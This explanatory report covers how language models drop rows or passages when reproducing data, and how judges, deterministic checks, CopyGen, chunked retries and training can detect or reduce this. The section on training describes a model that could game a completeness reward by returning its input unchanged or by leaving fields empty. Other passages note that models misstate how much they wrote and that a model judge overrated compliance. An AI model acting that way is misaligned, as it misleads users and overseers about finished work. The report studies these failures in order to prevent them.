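A further test compared eight designs for a judge that considers the whole note at once. They differed in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. One measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its repaired version, with 0.5 expected from guessing. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it had been omitted.

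In practice a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The table compares the best results for two kinds of whole-note judge with the results for two methods that list the facts first.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Whole note, score from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
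| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first judge caught the most omissions but also flagged almost a third of the complete notes. Changing the prompt wording helped little. Composo's own judge had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt. Deleting that line lowered its detection rate from 16.4 to 13.1 per cent. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6 per cent, but the judge still flagged 12.1 per cent of complete notes.

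Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge no passage to examine. Their first remedy was to have a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check the note for each one, so that it looks for specific facts rather than for gaps. The second remedy came from an optimisation program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score better. One of its prompts contained much the same procedure, and it worked once the researchers gave the model room to reason. A companion paper, *One note in three* (2026), reports that the model caught 58.9 per cent of the omissions graded critical when using this prompt.

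Even the better method missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes lack a fact. The first method would flag about 25 of these and 24 of the complete notes. The second would flag about 37 and 56, so more than half of its flags would be false. Both methods failed when a fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The researchers chose the thresholds for both methods after seeing the results, which may make the methods look more accurate than they are.

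How poorly whole-note judges perform depends partly on the model. A Gemini model given one of the researchers' prompts caught about 20 per cent of the omissions and wrongly flagged less than 4 per cent of complete notes. The improvement may come from the model's reasoning, which the researchers could not switch off.

People may not share the asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, roughly the same share as for factual errors. The task was different, but the result suggests that human reviewers miss many errors of both kinds.

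Giving a judge model the correct answer also helps it check other models' answers about tables. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find values that other models had misquoted or left out when answering questions about tables. The answer under review sometimes misled the judge into accepting an error, so the researchers gave it the correct answer to each question. Manual inspection then showed that the judge was about 93 per cent accurate.

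Missing content is much easier to detect in a reproduction task than in a clinical note. The output should contain all 200 source rows, so a program can check each one exactly, without anyone having to decide which facts belong.

### A medication list with drugs missing

When a patient enters or leaves hospital, staff compare the list of current drugs with new prescriptions. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested five open models on one step in this work, listing every active drug. He generated 200 artificial patient records and presented them as JSON, a table, sentences or a timeline, which made 20 combinations of model and format.

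Precision was higher than recall in 15 combinations, which means the models missed active drugs more often than they added wrong ones. The two measures were equal in the other five. Four of these ties came from BioMistral-7B, which produced no usable lists and scored zero on both measures. The fifth came from Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.985 on both.

When Mistral-7B listed patients' active drugs from JSON records, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.67. It left out hydrochlorothiazide, a common treatment for high blood pressure, for 34 of the 53 patients with an active prescription. Its recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for those with 11. The number of years in the record made no difference, so the model seems to have trouble writing a long list rather than reading a long history. Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to perfect even with 16 drugs.

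A drug missing from a model's list is harder to catch than one added by mistake, because only the added drug is there for the clinician to question. A clinician who assumes the list is complete may let a necessary treatment lapse. Pator suggests treating the listed drugs as confirmed but the list as incomplete, so that the reviewer concentrates on what is missing. However, the reviewer can only find a missing drug by going back to the full record, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

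A program could have done the whole task in this experiment, because each prescription had a status field and Pator built the answer key by selecting those marked "active". Real records are less tidy. The study also concerns extraction, where the model must decide which items belong on the list. Pator required exact names, so a correct drug with a slightly altered name counted as both wrong and missing. This lowers both measures, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

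### Checks that a program can run

A deterministic check is a calculation that always gives the same result for the same files. The simplest is an item count. If a program counts 200 rows in the source and 150 blocks in the JSON file, the output is 50 items short. The count should not come from the model, since models can lose count of repeated items and give wrong figures for how much they have written. Even an exact count can miss an omission if the model has also duplicated or invented a row. The deletion count that Laban and colleagues used for DELEGATE-52 has this weakness.

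If every item has a unique key, such as an inventory number, the program can compare the two sets of keys:

```
missing = source_keys - output_keys
extra   = output_keys - source_keys
```

The first line gives the rows to restore. The second gives invented rows. If the model has miscopied a key, the same device appears in both results, once under the right number and once under the wrong one. Finding duplicated rows requires counting each key separately, because a set contains each key only once. The check would also miss a shortened maintenance note. To find it, the program has to match the rows by key and compare every field.

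A text diff compares two versions line by line and shows every deletion and addition. It suits tasks that should leave most of the text unchanged, such as correcting the spelling in a contract. A missing clause appears as deleted lines with nothing in their place. After a conversion from a table to JSON, however, every line is different, so the program has to convert both files to the same structure before comparing them.

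A checksum is a short value that a program calculates from all the characters in a file. Files with different checksums differ, and files with matching checksums are almost certainly identical. Comparing checksums is a strong test of a verbatim copy, but it doesn't show what changed, and a copy with one extra space fails just as a copy missing 50 rows does.

The length ratio is the output's length divided by the source's. It is useful when no list of items exists, but only if the expected ratio is known. Suppose the technician's original table takes 6,000 tokens. The complete JSON file takes 10,000 because it repeats the field names in every block, so its ratio is 1.67. The 150-row file takes 7,500, a ratio of 1.25. A rule that flagged only outputs shorter than their source would accept the incomplete file.

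| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | a change in the number of items | omissions offset by duplicates or inventions, shortened fields |
| Key comparison | which items are missing or extra | shortened fields, items without a unique key |
| Field comparison by key | missing and altered values in each row | items without a unique key |
| Text diff | every change in wording | little, but reformatting hides real losses among harmless changes |
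| Checksum | any change at all | almost nothing, but it cannot locate the change or tell whether it matters |
| Length ratio | large losses | small losses, or large ones in a format that adds text |

All of these checks depend on having the right source. If a file reader passed the model only 160 of a table's 200 rows, comparing the output with those 160 would not reveal the missing 40. After several rewrites, comparing the output with the previous version reveals only the latest losses. The program should compare each version with the technician's original table, allowing for any changes the technician has requested since.

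### Whole passages missing from transcriptions

Sometimes the source is an image with no text version to compare with the output. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, using 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They compared the output of 17 text-recognition systems, including general models that can read images, with correct transcriptions. For systems that accepted free-form instructions, the prompt included "Do not summarize."

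Some models still left out large parts of a page, at the beginning, middle or end. Others began correctly and then repeated the same few tokens, often after a long row of dots. Models have similar trouble copying repeated symbols, although here they also had to read a damaged image.

The researchers measured the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text. Missing passages raise this rate because each missing character counts as an insertion. Qwen 3.6, with reasoning, had the lowest median rate, 1.72 per cent, but its mean was 11.17 per cent, so it was very accurate on a typical page but badly wrong on a few. For example, if nine pages in ten had an error rate of 1.72 per cent, the tenth would need a rate of about 96 per cent to produce that mean.

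A user who saw only the median would be unlikely to know that such pages existed, so the rate for each page is more useful than either average. The error rate does not identify the kind of failure, because endless repetition also raises it. It is also a poor guide to changes of meaning that affect only a few characters, such as one person's name in place of another's.

An archive transcribing a page for the first time has no correct text from which to calculate the rate. Gardella and colleagues suggest that traditional and newer systems may fail in different places and that combining their output could help. By the same logic, if one system returns 60 lines for a page and another returns 35, someone should check the page image.

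### From symptoms to likely causes

The pattern of a loss can help identify its cause. The table below is an inference from the mechanisms described in earlier sections, and no study has tested it as a whole. "Smaller pieces" means pasting the source table in parts of, say, 25 rows and asking the model to reproduce each part separately.

| Likely cause | Stop reason | Place of the loss | Effect of smaller pieces | Effect of a higher verbosity setting |
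|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | token limit | the end, often in the middle of a row | loss disappears | none, or a slightly earlier cut |
| Stopping point learned in training | model's own end | the end | loss disappears or shrinks | uncertain |
| Preference or instruction for brevity | model's own end | anywhere, with placeholders or shortened notes | fewer missing rows, but notes may stay short | fewer losses |
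| Source incomplete in the model's context | model's own end | wherever the product cut the source | loss disappears if every piece arrives whole | none |
| Lost place while copying | model's own end, or token limit if the output loops | near repeated content, sometimes with duplicates | fewer errors if each piece has fewer repeats | little |

Splitting the data into smaller pieces should help with almost every cause, so an improvement does little to identify which one is responsible. The stop reason, where the product shows it, is the clearest sign of an output limit. Changing the verbosity setting is informative mainly if the missing rows return. Even then, the technician should repeat the request several times at each setting, because results vary between attempts.

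The technician can test whether the source reached the model. If row 180 is missing from the output, the technician can ask for that row alone, in the same conversation and without pasting it again. A correct answer shows that the model has access to the row. If the model can't find it or gives the wrong details, the product may have cut the source before the model received it. With a file reader or a search tool, though, the tool may fetch row 180 in response to the new question, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had the row the first time.

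## Ways to get complete output

The most reliable remedies use ordinary software to move the data and have the model decide only what should happen to it, so the model can't leave out rows because it doesn't write them.

### Keeping the data out of the answer

If the technician only wants to send the table to another program, the model can pass a reference to it. The product saves the table under a name such as `devices.csv`, the model writes that name in its tool call, and software opens the file and delivers every row. The name is equally short whether the table has 200 rows or 200,000. In Dai and Fan's tool-call test, the models had to write the sequence itself into the call, and copying failed after a few hundred items.

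To change the format, the model can write a program. This one turns a CSV file, a text table with commas between the columns, into JSON:

```
import csv, json

with open("devices.csv") as f:
    rows = list(csv.DictReader(f))

with open("devices.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(rows, f, indent=2)
```

The program takes well under 100 tokens, compared with 10,000 for the finished file. It handles each row in turn, so it can't lose its place among repeated notes or stop because the output has become long. The product needs the table as a file and a safe place to run code. If the technician pasted the rows into the chat and the product didn't save them, the model would have to type them into the program, and the copying problem would return.

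A program can also drop data. If the model adds a line to skip blank rows and identifies them by an empty price field, the program will remove every device without a recorded price. However, a programmer can find the mistake in that line, and correcting it restores all the lost rows. The program's output needs the same deterministic checks as a model's.

Programs are less useful when each item needs judgement. If the technician wants every device marked as urgent or not urgent, a person or a model has to read 200 maintenance notes, because a search for words such as "fault" would misclassify many of them. The model can still avoid rewriting the table by returning only an inventory number and a label for each device, which takes about eight tokens per device, or 1,600 in total. A program then adds the labels to the original rows. If the model skips a device, its row stays in the table with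 an empty label, which the program can easily find.

The case for this approach is based more on how programs work than on experiments. In the DELEGATE-52 test, models did worse with tools, but Laban and colleagues had excluded edits that a short program could complete, and this approach suits those edits best. The stronger models in that test used code more. GPT-5.4 used code execution for 45 per cent of its file work, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4.1.

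### Editing only what changes

Suppose the technician wants to correct three prices. The model could name the three devices and give the new values, and software could change those fields without touching the other 197 rows. Aider's unified diffs do this for code, and ACE's itemised updates do it for an agent's notes.

To edit a text instead of rewriting it in full, the model has to identify the place to change, usually by quoting the old text. If the quotation contains a mistake, the software finds no match and can report an error. If the quoted text occurs twice, the software can also report that, so the model can quote a longer passage. These failures are visible, whereas a full rewrite can lose a row and still look complete.

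A diff contains every changed line twice, in its old and new forms, so it is longer than the whole file when more than half of the lines change. The model can also miss an edit. If 40 devices have moved to a new room and the model updates only 30, the new file still has all 200 rows, so counting them won't reveal the error. The technician would have to search the new file for the old room number.

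### CopyGen

When an answer must contain long passages from the source, software can do part of the copying. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents CopyGen, which inserts source text while a model writes, without changing the model. Three small networks, trained on examples of copying, use the model's internal state to determine when to start copying, how much text to propose and how much of it to keep.

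To determine when to start copying, CopyGen first measures the longest match between the recent output and the source. In the experiments, the model continued to write normally if this match had fewer than five tokens. If the match has five or more tokens, the first network determines whether to start copying, since the model may already have reached the end of the requested passage.

The second network then estimates how many tokens to copy, and CopyGen takes that many from the source, starting after the match. If the match occurs in several places, CopyGen can prepare a proposal from each. When Qwen3-8B copied from scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens long.

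CopyGen verifies a proposal by running it through the model and calculating each token's margin, its lead over the strongest competing token. The third network adds a correction of up to 8 points in either direction. CopyGen keeps only the tokens before the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less. For the scientific articles, it kept a median of 140 tokens. If it has several proposals, it chooses the one with the longest accepted part. If the first token fails, the model writes a single token, with a similar correction to the scores of tokens that could continue the source.

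In one example, Qwen3-8B had to return a laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence. The next sentence began with "Control", whose margin was below zero. The correction raised the margin above zero, and the model continued with the rest of the passage. In another case, the correction restored a capital P that the model had changed to lower case.

Zhang and colleagues tested CopyGen on 765 requests from the copying tests described earlier. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the requested text exactly, apart from minor differences in spacing. The table shows the average share of exact matches for their three small models. Fine-tuning here means training the model itself on examples of the same tasks.

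| Material | Original model | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 23.6% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| Code | 76.9% | 82.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Random strings | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Average | 51.9% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 95.2% |

The gain in accuracy comes from the learned correction. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.5 per cent, almost the same as without CopyGen (60.3). A fixed correction of one point for every token also helped very little, because the margin can be the same where the model is about to make a mistake as where it should stop.

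CopyGen also raised the average speed from 59 to 901 tokens per second, because it can add a whole passage in one step. Much of this 15-fold gain comes from the random strings. In vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to serve models efficiently, CopyGen was about three times as fast as the original Qwen3-8B on the real documents, but only about 1.2 times as fast on code.

CopyGen needs access to the model's internal state, so customers who use a commercial model through an API can't add it. It also needs suitable training examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on articles and code, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on contracts at all.

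CopyGen may or may not help with the technician's table. It was tested on requests for passages, whereas the technician wants a whole file in a new format. Most fields are only a few tokens long, and JSON places a field name before each one, so outside the maintenance notes, the output would rarely match five consecutive tokens of the source. CopyGen also can't prevent every early ending. At the start of each step, it ends the answer if the end-of-turn token has the highest score. The correction can override that token only while CopyGen is verifying a proposed passage.

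### Numbered pieces with a retry

If the model has to write out all the data, a program can reduce omissions by splitting the data across several requests. Suppose the hospital's full inventory has 1,200 rows. The program divides it into 12 numbered pieces of 100 rows and sends each one separately. It compares the inventory numbers in each answer with those in the source, requests any incomplete piece again, and joins the results in order.

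If each piece comes back complete 97 per cent of the time, the chance that all 12 are complete is:

0.97^12 ≈ 0.69

With one retry, a piece remains incomplete only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time. The chance that all 12 are complete then rises to:

(1 − 0.0009)^12 ≈ 0.99

On average, this takes only 0.36 extra requests. But the calculation assumes that the two attempts fail independently and that the check catches every gap. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong.

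| Procedure | Chance that all 12 pieces are complete |
|---|---|
| No retry | 69% |
| One retry, both assumptions true | 99% |
| One retry, but the check misses a fifth of incomplete pieces | 92% |
| One retry, but it fails half the time | 83% |

A retry could fail half the time if the data causes the failure, for example because a piece contains many identical notes. Splitting that piece in two might then help more than a third attempt. The procedure in the third row is more dangerous than the one in the fourth, despite its higher figure (92 per cent against 83), because most of the gaps left by a weak check go unreported. When a retry fails and the check detects the failure, the system can report the gap.

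Splitting a 1,200-row table into 12 requests means that a retry repeats only 100 rows. It makes a complete first attempt more likely only if each row is more likely to be dropped in a longer answer, as would happen if the model had learned to stop around a certain length. If every row had the same independent chance of being dropped, 12 short answers would be as likely to lose a row as one long answer.

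Each request should contain only its own piece of the source. At 30 tokens per source row, the whole inventory takes 36,000 tokens, so including it in all 12 requests would take 432,000. Separate requests can take longer than a single one. Son, Baek and colleagues found in *Multi-Task Inference* that models completed two or three related tasks 1.46 times faster in one request than in several. A program can save time by sending the pieces simultaneously. The program also has to handle operations on the whole table, such as sorting rows or removing duplicates, because no single request contains every row.

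The program should count the rows. Dai and Fan tested 205 models on counting identical items, and the median model became unreliable beyond 50 items. Letting models reason first did not raise this median limit, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Rows with inventory numbers are easier to count than identical letters, but a program counts both exactly with very little computation.

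### Instructions and self-checking

The easiest remedy is to ask for complete output, though the model still has to do all the copying. Users often combine several instructions, such as "return every row", "do not use placeholders", "copy the notes verbatim", "keep the original order" and "finish with a row count". In 2024, a group led by Keno Harada at the University of Tokyo called the difficulty of following several instructions at once the "curse of instructions".

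*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow several instructions at once, using 216 writing tasks. The researchers added between one and ten compatible instructions to each task, such as including a certain word or avoiding commas, and checked the answers with a program. In all ten models tested, the chance of following every instruction fell as the number of instructions grew.

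In a Japanese conference paper, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (2025), the same group showed that multiplying the success rates of individual instructions gives a good estimate of how often a model will follow them all. When given three instructions together, GPT-4o followed all three 61.9 per cent of the time. Multiplying its success rates for each instruction alone predicted 65.2 per cent, and multiplying its slightly lower rates for each instruction when they appeared together gave 60.9 per cent. By the same rule, a model that followed each of the technician's five instructions 97 per cent of the time would follow all five 86 per cent of the time.

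Asking a model to check the result can hide the problem. When answers had to follow five instructions, a program found that 57.4 per cent followed all of them, but GPT-4o, as judge, accepted 81.5 per cent.

Including every required word in a text is somewhat like preserving every row of a dataset. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, a 2025 test in which a model writes a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, informally repeated the test in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize tried much longer lists. GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000, while DeepSeek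 V4 Pro left out nearly half of a list of 2,000.

The improvement is large, but 99 per cent of 5,000 items leaves 50 missing. A report can also mention the required words in any order and without further detail, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could reproduce 5,000 table rows.

A user can also ask a model to review and improve its own answer, a method called self-refinement. *RefineBench* (2025) suggests that models often fail to find what needs to change. After five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.5 per cent higher and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 43.6 per cent higher when given the complete list of evaluation criteria than when they had to find the faults themselves. For a table, a program can produce such a list from the inventory numbers in the source.

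Specific feedback also helped in *OctoBench* (2026), a test of programming agents. When an attempt failed some checks, *OctoBench* added those failures to the request as explicit requirements. ChatGLM-4.6's success rate rose by 16.8 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7.2. A second attempt without feedback might have produced some of these gains.

The technician is therefore likely to get a better result from "rows 0151 to 0200 are missing" than from "check that everything is there". The retry should ask for only those 50 rows, and a program should add them to the file. *Self-Refine* (2023), an early study of the method, reports that a revision can improve one aspect of an answer and make another worse. If the model rewrote all 200 rows, it could restore the end of the table but lose something in the middle.

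Little controlled evidence supports any particular wording. None of the studies described here gave a model the same long source with and without a phrase such as "return every row" and compared how many rows it returned. Ma and Liu asked for an exhaustive essay, which required new text rather than a copy of a source. In the archive study, the model left out passages despite being told not to summarise, but the researchers didn't test the prompt without that instruction.

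Wording affects exact copying. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with the original wording of each request and two rephrasings. On scientific articles, it scored 77.2 per cent with the original, 77.9 with the first rephrasing and 55.9 with the second. On code, the second rephrasing did best, with 89.5 per cent against 80.4 for the original. All three versions asked for exact text, so these results give no reason to expect one phrase to work for every document.

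### Training a model to return everything

Developers can also train the model on long outputs, which can make it stop later, or on copying, which can make its copies more exact. In the CopyGen table, fine-tuning on between 658 and 2,250 examples per type of material raised the average score from 51.9 to 91.3 per cent. Adding CopyGen then improved accuracy on real documents by less than one percentage point.

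However, the training and test requests were very similar. The original models did worse on contracts than on random strings, even though random strings have no meaning to guide copying. Their low score on contracts probably includes mistakes in choosing the clause or formatting the answer, which fine-tuning could correct without making the models better at copying in general.

A more direct approach is to reward completeness during reinforcement learning. A program could compare each answer with the source and calculate the share of rows reproduced. The preference-training studies described earlier did not use such a reward, so its effect on long tables is still a prediction.

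A model could get this reward by returning its input unchanged. Suppose the technician asks for all prices in another currency, and the reward gives 80 per cent of its weight to keeping the rows and 20 per cent to converting the prices. The table compares this reward with one that counts a row only if it is present and correctly converted.

| Answer | Rows kept | Prices converted | Weighted reward | Reward for correct rows only |
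|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input returned unchanged | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 150 rows, all converted | 75% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 200 rows, all converted | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The complete answer scores highest under both rewards. But if the model rarely manages a complete conversion, it does better under the weighted reward by doing nothing than by converting 150 rows. DELEGATE-52 had the same loophole, which is one reason Laban and colleagues checked that the models had attempted the edits. Training would make the loophole more serious, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

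Counting only correct rows closes the loophole, but the program then needs the correct results to check against. It can calculate a currency conversion, but then it could do the job without the model. It can't calculate the correct result when the request is to rewrite each maintenance note in plain language. Developers would need a separate way to judge those edits, and a model could learn to pass a lenient check by making trivial changes.

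A model could also pass a simple completeness check with incomplete output, such as 200 inventory numbers with every other field empty. The reward should therefore check every field that the request leaves unchanged against the source, and subtract points for duplicates and invented rows.

### When the system cannot return everything

If the full output won't fit, or a piece is still incomplete after a retry, the system should give the number of rows returned and the number expected, identify the missing rows, give the reason if known, and offer a way to get the rest. For example, it could write, "This file contains rows 1 to 80 of 200. Rows 81 to 200 did not fit within the output limit and can follow in a second file."

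A notice that the output is incomplete should come before the data. In Arize's tests with thousands of required words, GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report, stopped, and then added a notice that it could not produce the text "in full within the practical response limits of this interface". The notice was honest, but Arize points out that a user had to read the whole output to find out that the report was incomplete.

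If another program will read the file, a sentence before the JSON could make it unreadable, and a sentence in the chat window might never reach that program. The product can send a separate status record with the file:

```
{"complete": false, "returned": 80, "expected": 200,
 "missing": "0081-0200", "reason": "output limit"}
```

Software should record the row counts of the source and the finished file, because a model's own statement that all rows are present is not reliable. If the software has no source to compare with, it should record that the file has not been checked for completeness. The receiving program should not replace a full inventory with a file marked incomplete, since saving 80 rows over 200 would permanently lose the other 120.
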